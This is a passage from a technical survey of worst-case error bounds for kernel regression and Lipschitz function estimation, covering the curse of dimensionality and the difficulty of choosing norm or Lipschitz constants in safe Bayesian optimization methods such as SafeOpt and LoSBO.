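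Scharnhorst and colleagues found a similar gap on the Hénon function. They compared the three kinds of bound in 18 settings, using normally distributed noise clipped to the noise bound. The optimal bounds were the narrowest in every setting, and the 99% confidence Gaussian-process bounds were the widest. With grid samples and a noise bound of 1, the average widths were 6.21 for the optimal bounds, 11.07 for the closed-form bounds and 605 for the Gaussian-process bounds.

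Doubling Γ to 2,400 raised the optimal width only to 8.50 but almost doubled the Gaussian-process width, to 1,205. The term Γ·σ(x) must therefore account for nearly all of the Gaussian-process width, so a better treatment of noise would have helped little. The deterministic bounds are narrower largely because they subtract the part of the norm already needed to fit the data.

### When independent noise helps

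Averaging many samples reduces random noise, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the estimate at x is the plain average of 100 nearby outputs, each wrong by up to 0.1. The average can be wrong by 0.1 if all the errors have the same sign, but if they are independent with mean zero, it is wrong by at most 0.027 with 95% probability.

Lahr and colleagues measured this trade-off. They assume a limit E on the noise energy, the sum of the squared errors, and nothing about independence. Their upper bound is the smallest value of μ(x) + β·σ(x) over all positive λ, with

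β² = Γ² + E/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Any λ gives a valid bound, so only one number needs tuning. In the two-sample example with E = 0.02, setting λ = 0.01 gives an upper bound of 2.34 at x = 0.5. The best λ, about 0.6, gives 1.99, the same bound as the convex programme gives.

With more samples, the convex programme is tighter if each error has its own limit than if only their total energy is limited. For example, 100 errors of at most 0.1 have a total energy of at most 1, but an energy limit of 1 would also allow a single error of 1.

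Lahr and colleagues drew random functions of norm 1 and took up to 1,000 samples with independent noise of at most 0.01. With few samples, their bounds were much narrower than a 99% probabilistic bound based on Abbasi-Yadkori's result. With more samples, their bounds stopped improving, while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking and eventually became narrower. But the probabilistic bound can be misleadingly narrow if the noise is biased or correlated, as it would be for a thermometer calibrated with slightly impure tin.

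*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) derives narrower probabilistic bounds by treating the two sources of error separately. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the outputs, μ(x) = h₁y₁ + … + hₙyₙ. Its error is at most Γ times a quantity slightly smaller than σ(x), plus the absolute value of the same weighted sum with the noise in place of the outputs. Only the second part depends on the noise distribution. In the two-sample example the parts are 1.36 and 0.17, so the interval is ±1.53 instead of ±4.02. This bound holds for one input and one sample size chosen in advance. To cover every input at once, the paper applies the bound on a fine grid and adds a margin for the inputs between grid points.

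In their tests with one to three input coordinates and up to 1,000 samples, these bounds were narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting. An older bound by Fiedler and two co-authors was up to 7.5% narrower with few samples, but it got worse as the number of samples grew.

The method also covers correlated noise and noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution, but weaker assumptions make the bounds much wider. Teutsch and colleagues simulated a controller under heavy-tailed chi-squared noise. After 1,000 samples, the controller could find a provably safe action in 71.6% of the test states using a bound based on the tail's decay rate, but it never found one using a bound based only on the variance.

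*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) handles any noise that a computer can simulate, including heavy-tailed noise whose size depends on the input. The method simulates many noise values for each measurement and uses the largest as a noise bound. For a single output, 299 simulated values are enough for 95% confidence that a new error exceeds the bound at most 1% of the time. That 1% applies to each measurement separately, so the chance of at least one error exceeding the bound grows with the number of measurements. The stated confidence doesn't appear to account for this.

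### The kernel distance

A norm bound also limits how much f can change between two inputs. By the reproducing property, f(x) − f(x′) is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − k(·, x′), so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·dₖ(x, x′), where dₖ(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

The kernel distance dₖ is the distance between the two peaks as vectors. A function with norm at most Γ is therefore Lipschitz with constant Γ with respect to dₖ. Tokmak and colleagues use this bound to decide which untested settings are safe.

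The Lipschitz envelopes remain valid with Γ in place of L and the kernel distance dₖ in place of the usual distance, but they are looser than the bound from the power function. In the two-sample example with Γ = 2, dₖ from 0 to 0.5 is 0.887, so the envelopes give a range of −0.77 to 2.77 at 0.5, while the power function gives −0.20 to 1.97.

The relation between dₖ and ordinary distance depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, dₖ(x, x′) is at most ‖x − x′‖/ℓ, so every function of norm at most Γ has an ordinary Lipschitz constant of at most Γ/ℓ. For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), dₖ(x, x′) is at most √(2|x − x′|), which gives only a Hölder condition with exponent ½. This kernel's space contains functions that are infinitely steep at some points.

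In the Hénon experiment, the Lipschitz constant Γ/ℓ is 1,200/5 = 240, although the function's steepest slope is about 17.6. Envelopes with L = 240 would allow f to change by up to 240 within one unit of a sample, yet the optimal bounds on the grid had an average width of 8.93. A norm bound for this kernel also restricts curvature and every higher derivative, which a Lipschitz constant doesn't.

### What the choice of kernel assumes

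These extra restrictions can be false. Every function in the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel is analytic, so its values on any small region determine it everywhere. The tents and the bump function β that fitted the five zeros are not analytic, so they are outside this RKHS whatever Γ is. A real system with a switch or a saturating valve may have corners, and then no Γ would be correct. The RKHS of exp(−|x − x′|) contains the tents, but the bounds it gives for smooth functions are usually wider.

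Even the Hénon function lies outside the space that Scharnhorst and colleagues used. Every function in that space extends analytically from the square to the whole plane, and its absolute value never exceeds its norm. The Hénon function's only analytic extension is its own formula, which decreases without bound as z₁ grows, so no finite Γ is strictly valid. If some function of norm at most Γ stays within η of f throughout the square, adding η to both the noise bound and the final error bound makes the guarantee correct, but this requires assuming a value for η as well.

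Some kernels, such as the squared-exponential kernel, are universal, which means that functions in their RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain as closely as one likes. Γ is still needed with a universal kernel, because closer approximations can require ever larger norms. For example, a function in the squared-exponential space with ℓ = 1 needs a norm of at least roughly 10,000 to imitate the tent that rises by 1,000 over a distance of 0.1.

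If the space is small, like the polynomials of a known degree, a limit on the noise is enough and Γ isn't needed. For example, the kernel 1 + x·x′ produces only straight lines. Lahr and colleagues show that their bound reduces to Fogel's 1979 result for linear models.

### A prior is not a norm bound

A Gaussian process can also serve as a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over functions that represents someone's beliefs before seeing the data. In the two-sample example with exact outputs, the posterior at 0.5 has mean 0.887 and standard deviation 0.680, so its 95% interval runs from −0.45 to 2.22. The calculation does not use Γ, but the overall scale of the kernel has a similar effect, since multiplying the kernel by 4 doubles the standard deviation.

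Unlike the bounds above, this interval is probabilistic. If many functions were drawn from the prior, 95% of those passing through these two points would lie in the interval at 0.5. A norm bound rules out every function with a norm above Γ and gives an interval that contains f(0.5) for every remaining function that passes through the two points.

The two assumptions even conflict when they use the same kernel. Scharnhorst and colleagues note that if the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, a function drawn from the Gaussian process almost surely lies outside it. With the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the random functions have no slope anywhere, while the RKHS norm requires the squared slope to have a finite integral. If f were a draw from the prior and n of its values were known exactly, the squared norm ‖s‖² of the interpolant would have expected value n. The norm would be around 10 after 100 samples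 and around 100 after 10,000, so enough samples would refute any Γ.

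## How many samples do such bounds need?

The bounds from a Lipschitz constant or a norm limit shrink as the samples fill the input space. This takes relatively few samples when the function has one or two inputs, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. No method can avoid this growth for a class as broad as the Lipschitz functions.

### Counting samples for a Lipschitz function

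Suppose f has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, so its domain is a d-dimensional cube. Let the distance between two points be the largest difference in any coordinate, and let L = 1. The goal is to estimate f from exact samples with an error of at most 0.1 at every point.

The midpoint of the Lipschitz envelopes has an error of at most L·h, so a fill distance h of 0.1 is small enough. Dividing each side of the cube into five equal parts gives 5ᵈ small cubes of side 0.2. With a sample at the centre of each, every point is within 0.1 of a sample, so 5ᵈ samples suffice.

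A smaller number never suffices:

1. The points within 0.1 of a given sample form a cube of side 0.2, whose volume is 1/5ᵈ.
2. Fewer than 5ᵈ such cubes have a total volume below 1 and cannot cover the domain. Some point x therefore lies at a distance r > 0.1 from the nearest sample.
3. A tent of height r at x, falling by 1 per unit of distance, has L = 1 and is zero at every sample. So does the same tent turned upside down.
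4. If all the recorded outputs are zero, f could be either tent, and any estimate at x is off by at least r for one of them.

For other values the count is (L/2ε)ᵈ, where ε is the permitted error and L/2ε is a whole number.

| Inputs | Samples for an error of 0.1 | Samples for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10 billion |
| 784 (an image of 28 × 28 pixels) | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

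Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. With L = 1, any f in this class changes by at most 1 across the whole cube, and a single sample at the centre guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

More samples are needed under the ordinary Euclidean distance, because the corners of a small cube are far from its centre. *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional Cʳ-functions* (Krieg, 2018) shows by comparing volumes that any n samples leave some point at a Euclidean distance of at least √d/(5·n^(1/d)) from all of them. For the image and 5⁷⁸⁴ samples, this bound is 28/25 = 1.12, so a function with L = 1 in the Euclidean sense could still be off by 1.12 at that point.

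Some learning problems, such as learning an operator, have no finite d. An operator takes a whole function as its input, as when engineers compute a temperature field from a distribution of heat sources. *Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning* (2025) reports that earlier analyses found that learning Lipschitz operators requires an extremely large number of samples. It derives what its authors believe are the first general upper and lower bounds on the smallest error any method can reach when learning bounded Lipschitz operators from noisy data.

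### What smoothness buys

Suppose now that every derivative of f up to order s is at most 1 in size. Squeezing a bump to radius r multiplies its s-th derivative by 1/rˢ, so its height can be at most proportional to rˢ. Since n samples leave a gap of radius proportional to n^(−1/d), the worst-case error is at least a constant times n^(−s/d). Krieg describes a method that reaches this rate. It samples f on a regular grid and at a small cloud of points around each grid point, estimates the derivatives from the clouds, and approximates f near each grid point with a Taylor polynomial.

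Random noise in the outputs makes the error fall more slowly as n grows. For s = 1, one estimate of f(x) is the average of the outputs within a distance r of x. The function varies by about r in that neighbourhood, which causes an error of about r. The average covers about n·rᵈ outputs, so noise with standard deviation σ adds an error of about σ/√(n·rᵈ). A smaller r reduces the first error and increases the second. They are equal when r^(2+d) = σ²/n, which gives an error of about (σ²/n)^(1/(2+d)). For smoother functions, fitting a polynomial in each neighbourhood improves this to (σ²/n)^(s/(2s+d)).

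DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, prove that no method does better in order of magnitude, and join the two cases in one formula. When smoothness and error are both averages of the same kind, the best achievable worst-case error is of the order

n^(−s/d) + (σ²/n)^(s/(2s+d)),

as long as the second term is below 1. Earlier results held for a fixed σ and hid its effect in unspecified constants, so they did not turn into the noiseless rate as σ went to zero. In the new formula noise starts to dominate when σ exceeds about n^(−s/d), the error that exact data would leave.

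From these rates one can work out how many times more samples it takes to halve the error:

| Inputs | Bounded derivatives | Exact data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 784 | 10 | 4 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

Noise quadruples the number of samples needed in every row, provided that it is independent from sample to sample. Taking more samples would not remove a constant bias.

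A norm bound behaves differently because it limits an integral. In a Sobolev space, the squared norm is the integral of the squares of all derivatives up to order s. A bump of height 1 and radius r has an s-th derivative of about 1/rˢ over a volume of about rᵈ, so its squared norm is about r^(d−2s). If s is below d/2, this goes to zero as the bump narrows. A spike of any height then satisfies any norm bound Γ if it is narrow enough, so the data give no bound on the function's value at an unseen input. The space is an RKHS only if s exceeds d/2, which for the 784-pixel image means at least 393 derivatives.

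When the condition holds, the largest error over the domain is of order Γ·n^(−s/d + 1/2) for well-placed exact samples, while the average error falls as n^(−s/d). Both rates follow from a formula quoted in Voigtlaender's *Lᵖ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (2022). The kernel exp(−|x − x′|) corresponds to s = 1 and d = 1, so its bound should fall as 1/√n. This matches the power function, which equals √tanh(g/2), or roughly √(g/2), halfway between two samples a distance g apart. With Γ = 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on the interval from 0 to 1 takes about 200 samples, whereas ten are enough for a function with a Lipschitz constant of 2. The norm bound requires more samples because it permits steep rises over short stretches.

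### Smooth to every order

Smoothness does not always remove the curse of dimensionality, although the table might suggest that enough of it would. Novak and Woźniakowski (2009), in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable*, studied functions on the unit cube for which f and all its derivatives are at most 1 in size. For any fixed d, the error eventually falls faster than any power of 1/n. But until n reaches 2^⌊d/2⌋, the worst-case error is exactly 1, the same as always answering zero without taking any samples. For the image, the threshold is 2³⁹², or about 10¹¹⁸.

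For example, with two inputs and one sample at (0.5, 0.5), the function x₁ + x₂ − 1 is zero at the sample and equals 1 at (1, 1), and none of its derivatives exceeds 1. For more inputs, Novak and Woźniakowski add them in pairs, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₃ + x₄ and so on, and take all polynomials in which each z appears at most to the first power. When d is even, such a polynomial has 2^(d/2) coefficients. Requiring it to be zero at fewer than 2^(d/2) samples gives fewer equations than unknowns, so some nonzero polynomial satisfies them all. This polynomial can be scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1. It is linear in each z, which runs over an interval of length 2, so its slope in z is half the difference between its values at the two ends. Both values lie between −1 and 1, so the slope is at most 1 in absolute value. No derivative therefore exceeds 1, and the polynomial is in the class.

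The result also covers other linear measurements, such as an average of f over a region. If the mean absolute value of every derivative is at most 1, and the error is also measured as a mean absolute value, the threshold is still exponential in d, at 2^(d/4) with d/4 rounded down. For ten inputs, though, the original threshold is only 32, so the theorem does not show that smooth functions of ten inputs are impractical to learn.

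*The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2013) proves that the curse can apply even to estimating a single number, the integral of f. This holds even for infinitely differentiable functions if the limits on successive derivatives are loose enough. These are worst-case results. Averaging f at n random points estimates the integral with a typical error proportional to 1/√n for any d, but a particular draw of points can give a larger error.

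Krieg mentions a smaller class of smooth functions that avoids the curse of dimensionality. For each order k, it limits the sum of the maximum absolute values of all k-th partial derivatives, each divided by a factorial. For k = 1, the steepest slopes in the d coordinate directions may add up to at most 1. This excludes x₁ + x₂ − 1, whose slopes add up to 2, and any other function that depends strongly on many inputs.

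### Adding up one input at a time

The remaining ways to reduce the number of samples also exclude functions, and the more they exclude, the more likely they are to exclude the ground truth. One method allows only additive functions, which are sums of functions of one input each, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). If L = 1 under the maximum distance, 4d + 1 samples then guarantee an error of at most 0.1, whereas 5ᵈ are needed without this restriction.

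We take one sample at the centre of the cube, then move each input in turn to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 while the others stay at 0.5. To predict f at a new point, we start from the output at the centre and, for each input, add the change recorded at the nearest setting tried. If gᵢ has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, its contribution is off by at most 0.1·Lᵢ. The constants add up to at most 1, since otherwise moving every input in its steepest direction at once would violate the limit on f. The image now needs 3,137 samples.

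But suppose the ground truth is (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). It has L = 1, and it is zero at all 3,137 samples because at most one input differs from 0.5 in each sample. Where both inputs are 1, it equals 0.25, so the bound of 0.1 is false, and the samples can't reveal this. Additivity rules out every interaction of this kind, such as two drugs that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

The bound also grows when f is only approximately additive. If f stays within η of an additive function with L = 1, the bound for this method rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 2dη, because the prediction sums as many as d recorded changes. For the image with η = 0.001, the bound is about 1.7. More samples in a better arrangement could reduce this increase, but would give up some of the saving in samples.

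### A few directions, or a thin set of inputs

A ridge function depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs, f(x) = g(a·x). This rules out most functions in which several inputs matter in different ways, such as x₁² + x₂². Learning a ridge function still requires finding both g and the weights a. In *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube suffers from the curse of dimensionality*, Doerr and Mayer (2019) prove that the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs if the error must be small everywhere.

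A counting argument makes this plausible. Let each input run from −1 to 1 and each weight be 1/d or −1/d, with the signs unknown. Let g be zero up to ½ and then rise with slope 1. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, at any given sample, f is nonzero for at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the sign patterns. So for any set of fewer than e^(d/8) samples, some sign pattern makes f zero at every sample, even though f equals ½ at the corner of the cube that matches the pattern. For 784 inputs, e^(d/8) is about 4 × 10⁴².

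Further conditions remove the difficulty. If the weights are known to be non-negative and to sum to 1, then f(t, t, …, t) = g(t), so samples along the diagonal measure g directly. Changing one input at a time where g is steep then gives estimates of the weights. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) covers functions of several weighted sums.

Sometimes the inputs fill only a thin part of the cube. Photographs of one machine part from a camera with three adjustable settings form a roughly three-dimensional set, however many pixels they have. The doubling dimension measures this as the smallest D for which any ball in the set can be covered by 2ᴰ balls of half its radius. *Functions with average smoothness* (Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2020) uses the standard fact that (2R/t)ᴰ points are enough to come within t of everything in a set of diameter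 R. With R = 1, t = 0.1 and D = 3, that is 8,000 points. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) uses the same D to bound the fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for numerical outputs. For Lipschitz functions the bound is (LR/γ)^(D+1), where γ is the scale of the differences that matter.

This restriction rules out inputs rather than functions. Outside the set, f could take any values that L permits. A photograph taken through a scratched lens may be far from every sample, which would make its error bound large.

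### Waves and average slopes

The Barron class consists of functions built from waves whose amplitudes, each multiplied by one plus the wave's frequency, add up to less than a fixed limit. Voigtlaender proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best root-mean-square error from n exact samples of a function with d inputs falls as n^(−(1/2 + 1/d)). Halving that error takes about four times as many samples, even with 784 inputs. The largest error falls only as n^(−1/d), the same rate as for Lipschitz functions.

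The two rates differ because the Barron class limits the height of bumps more strictly when there are many of them. A single bump of radius r may have a height proportional to r, as in the Lipschitz class, so pointwise guarantees are no better than for that class. Adding up N such bumps of random sign in separate places multiplies the Barron norm by about √N, so each bump must be lower by that factor. The Barron class therefore excludes functions with a full-sized independent bump in every small cube, which the Lipschitz class allows.

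Voigtlaender did not study how the constants in the improved rate depend on d, so the rate might take effect only when n is enormous. It also requires a nonlinear method. Any method that returns a fixed weighted sum of the outputs, as the minimum-norm interpolant does, still suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

Another option is to limit the average slope instead of the steepest one. Ashlagi and colleagues compare each input with every other input, take the largest ratio of change in output to distance, and average these largest ratios over the distribution of inputs. For example, a function of one input, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, might be 0 up to the midpoint, climb steadily to 1 over a width of 0.001, and stay there. Its Lipschitz constant L is 1,000, but its average slope is about 13. Ashlagi and colleagues show that the average can largely replace L in bounds that grow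 as Lᵈ.

This class excludes functions that are steep over a large share of the inputs. It allows steepness in rare places, so the guarantee covers only the average error. The exponent still depends on the number of input variables, d. The original error bound shrinks as n^(−1/(8d)), so when d = 3, halving it takes about 17 million times as many samples. *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski, 2023) improves the rates to nearly optimal and extends them to functions that satisfy a Hölder condition on average.

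### Lipschitz functions of Gaussian inputs

*Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (Bizeul and Klartag, 2025) keeps the whole Lipschitz class and restricts the distribution of the inputs instead. If the d inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and L = 1 under the Euclidean distance, the best achievable mean squared error from n noisy samples is of order ln d/ln n, at least for n between d⁵ and a limit that grows almost exponentially in √d. A fixed mean squared error ε therefore requires d^(c/ε) samples for some constant c, which is polynomial in d, whereas the usual methods need exponentially many.

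Fewer samples are needed because f varies little over Gaussian inputs. Two random inputs with 784 coordinates are typically about 40 apart, so f could differ by 40 between them, yet its variance is never more than 1. A polynomial of degree m can approximate f with a mean squared error of at most 1/(m + 1), so the learner only has to estimate the polynomial's coefficients. Bizeul and Klartag extend the result to some other distributions, including the uniform distribution on a cube, after suitable rescaling.

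Polynomial growth can still produce impractically large numbers. For a mean squared error of 0.1, the approximation theorem requires a polynomial of degree 9, which in 784 variables has about 3 × 10²⁰ coefficients. For an error of 0.01, it requires degree 99 and about 10¹³³ coefficients.

The fitted polynomial may also be extremely steep in regions that samples rarely reach. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a method for learning a function with the same Lipschitz constant λ as the ground truth, for any λ of at least 1. The method first fits a polynomial while penalising slopes above λ. The lower Lipschitz envelope would repair the remaining steep regions, but computing it takes too much computation, so the method uses an approximation estimated from random points near each input. The number of samples and the running time are both (d + 1)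 raised to a power that is polynomial in λ/ε, where ε is the average error. According to Lange and colleagues, no previously known method of this kind took less than exponential time.

The earlier pointwise bound with two Lipschitz constants also applies to this learned function. But when the input has 784 Gaussian coordinates, its typical distance to a sample is 40, which makes the bound's distance term 80λ.

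## Can the Lipschitz constant or the norm bound be learned from the data?

The bounds from a Lipschitz constant or a norm limit hold only if the assumed L or Γ is large enough. Finite data can show that a proposed value is too small, but not that it is large enough. Users therefore have to guess the value, estimate it under a further assumption, or derive it from what they know about the system.

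### Why data give only lower limits

With exact samples, the steepest observed slope is the largest value of |yᵢ − yⱼ|/d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of samples. It cannot exceed L, but it can be far smaller, as with the five zeros, where it is 0.

Suppose someone proposes a cleverer rule, which takes any finite set of samples and returns a number that is at least L for every Lipschitz function. No such rule exists:

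1. Sample any function f with Lipschitz constant L, and let R be the number that the rule returns.
2. Pick an unseen input x and a radius r small enough that no sample lies within r of x.
3. Add to f a tent that has height a at x and falls to zero at distance r. The records stay the same, so the rule returns R again.
4. Between x and the edge of the tent, the tent falls by a while f changes by at most L·r. The new function therefore has a constant of at least a/r − L, which exceeds R once a is larger than r·(R + L).

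The norm of the minimum-norm interpolant s is likewise only a lower bound on the norm of f. In the example with f(0) = f(1) = 1, s has norm 1.209. The function g built for x = 0.5 is zero at both data points, so s + 100g fits the same two records, but its norm is about 68. Larger multiples of g raise the norm without limit.

Letting the rule fail occasionally doesn't help. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the rule's answer is large enough with probability at least 95% whatever the function is. Now suppose we add a tent with a base of width 0.00001 and a slope of one billion to a constant function. With probability at least 99%, no sample lands under the tent, so the data are the same as without it. The rule must return at least a billion in 95% of cases when the tent is there, so it must do so in at least 94% of cases when it isn't. The same argument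 works for any slope, so for a constant function the rule would have to return infinity at least 94% of the time.

Noise complicates the lower limit too. Two readings of a constant function, taken 0.001 apart and each wrong by up to 0.1, can differ by 0.2, which gives an apparent slope of 200. Subtracting 2δ̄ from the difference in outputs before dividing by the distance gives a valid lower limit. If the noise is random, averaging repeated readings gives a lower confidence limit. For example, suppose 100 readings are taken at each of two inputs 0.1 apart, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the two averages differ by 0.5. Then, with 95% confidence, the true values differ by at least 0.477, so L is at least 4.77. The narrow-tent argument rules out an upper confidence limit of the same kind.

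### What happens when users guess

The tuning algorithm SafeOpt relies on an interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x), and a valid β requires Γ. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review covering 110 hardware studies, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report that engineers in most applications instead set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. They add that this often invalidates the guarantee, though it may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

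Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a function leaves the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) at any point when β is 2. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 on [−2, 2] and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy samples for each. On average, a function left the interval in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

That standard deviation is close to the largest possible for counts between 0 and 10,000 with a mean of 2,727. The maximum is about 4,454, reached only if every count is either 0 or 10,000. The interval therefore probably held almost always for most of the functions and failed almost always for a sizeable minority. Someone tuning a single machine can't tell from the average which kind of function the machine has. However, the samples all came from between 0 and 1, while the check covered the whole range from −2 to 2, so many of the failures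 may have occurred where there were no data.

A failed interval is harmless if the algorithm never acts on it. In a second experiment, SafeOpt itself chose the inputs, with β = 2. The 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 mentioned earlier come from this experiment and are for one function, the worst of the 100 in the team's summary. Averaged over all 100 functions, 3.95% of runs were unsafe.

A separate experiment used the valid formula for β with a false norm bound of 2.5, when the true norm was again 10. On the same function as before, 1,338 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe input, although the formula's guarantee allowed at most 100. With the correct bound of 10, no runs did.

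The summary covers these settings, a norm bound twice as large as it should be, and LoSBO, the team's alternative, which uses only a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound for safety. Final performance measures how good the algorithm's final recommended setting is, where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the true maximum.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
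|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, Γ = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, Γ = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, Γ = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, but with Γ = 2.5 the worst function's failure rate is 13 times the permitted 1%. The average failure rate is below 1%, so checking only the average would have missed this.

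In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) also tested SafeOpt on simulated robots with a norm bound that was too low. They saw frequent safety violations, including crashes of a simulated lunar lander. Stenger and colleagues cite a study in which Wischnewski and co-workers traced safety violations on real hardware to wrongly chosen Gaussian process settings.

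### What an overcautious constant costs

The obvious response, choosing a very large constant, can prevent more runs from starting. In the table, doubling the correct norm bound raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%.

SafeOpt can move on from a setting only if that setting's lower limit, μ − β·σ, is above the safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues assumed a noise variance of 0.01, so σ is about 0.1 at an input that the algorithm has measured once. Since β is at least Γ, the lower limit there is at least about 1.0 below the estimate when Γ is 10, and 2.0 below when Γ is 20. If the estimate at the first setting doesn't exceed the threshold by that much, the algorithm can only measure that setting again, and halving σ takes about four times as many measurements.

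A Lipschitz constant that is too large can stall a search in the same way. In the earlier example of a robot controller with a measured performance of 5, a noise bound of 0.2 and a threshold of 2, the radius of safe settings is 2.8/L. If the engineer considers only settings on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, any L above 28 makes the radius smaller than the spacing, so the search cannot move from its starting setting.

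Where safety is not at stake, the drawback of a cautiously large L is that it requires more samples. Doubling L as a precaution multiplies the number needed for a given error by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of input variables. For ten variables, that is a factor of 1,024.

A user who accepts these drawbacks still has to decide what counts as large. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this is particularly hard for the RKHS norm, since few people know whether 20 or 2,000 would be a cautious value in a given application. In a toy example by Tokmak and Krishnan's team, the true norm was 5. A guess of 25 kept SafeOpt safe but prevented it from finding the best setting in the available trials, while a guess of 1 led to unsafe trials.

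### Relying on the Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO's safety rule doesn't use Γ, so the user can tune β during the search, but the rule does need a correct L.

In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function, and they kept it correct even when they gave LoSBO the wrong kernel and the wrong lengthscale. The zeros in the table therefore confirm the proof but don't show how LoSBO behaves with a wrong guess for L. In the robot example, guessing L = 4 gives a safe radius of 0.7. If the true constant is 8, the performance at that distance could be as low as 4.8 − 8 × 0.7 = −0.8, well below the threshold of 2.

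In response to LoSBO, Tokmak and Krishnan's team argue that estimating a Lipschitz constant is "similarly nontrivial" to estimating an RKHS norm. Stenger and colleagues, who include two of LoSBO's inventors, agree that finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is not trivial.

The critics are right about estimation from data, since the tent and the function g make both kinds of estimate fail in the same way. The argument for L is that it is easier to bound than the norm without data. It is a rate of change, in units such as degrees per second, and an engineer may know a limit on it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* says that reliably bounding the RKHS norm from established engineering knowledge is currently impossible.

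Safe exploration adds another difficulty, because functions are often steepest where sampling is not allowed. Tokmak and Krishnan's team give the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a fixed factor at every step. After 100,000 steps, a factor of 0.9999 shrinks the distance to about 0.00005 times its original value, while a factor of 1.0001 increases it about 22,000-fold. A performance measure based on that distance therefore collapses when the factor rises slightly above 1, but an engineer who samples only safe values sees only the region where the measure changes slowly.

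### Estimating the norm with random functions

Several methods do produce a number for Γ. By the proof above, each of them must assume something new.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) proposed *PACSBO*, a version of SafeOpt that estimates the norm while it runs. The method generates thousands of random functions that pass through the recorded points, up to noise, and computes the norm of each. Each function is a weighted sum of about 100 peaks. The data fix the weights of the peaks at the sampled inputs, and the method draws the other weights at random between −ᾱ and ᾱ, where the user chooses ᾱ. The estimate must be at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

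In three examples with a true norm of 1, this value was 5.71 with 5 samples, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The estimate became less conservative with more data but stayed above the true norm.

The new assumption is that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. The paper acknowledges that one can construct functions for which this is false, especially if the true norm is very large, the samples are few and ᾱ is too small. The result also depends heavily on ᾱ, which the user chooses. If all the recorded outputs are exactly zero, for example, every random function is proportional to ᾱ, and so are the random norms and the final value.

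The 2025 successor by Tokmak and Krishnan's team replaces the assumption about the average with the assumption that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, which may be unknown. The method computes the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards roughly the 78 largest, and returns the largest that remains. The true norm is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 norms, as with the calibration errors in conformal prediction, so it exceeds the returned norm with a probability of about 8%. A neural network's prediction can raise the returned value, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that prediction.

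With the settings in the paper, the final guarantee, which holds with 99% confidence, is that every trial is safe with probability at least 89%. That may be too weak for a machine that can hurt someone. The team also discusses the assumption behind the guarantee. The function being tuned is a single fixed function, and nobody can draw from the source that produced it, so they write that they are essentially in the Bayesian setting, where the random functions act as a prior.

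In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the permitted rate. But the team built these functions from randomly placed peaks with random weights, much like the functions the method generates. The test is therefore good evidence that the mathematics and the code work, but weaker evidence about other kinds of functions. In an experiment on a real pendulum, the algorithm improved the controller considerably over 30 iterations without any unsafe trials. This result is more persuasive, though it is a single case.

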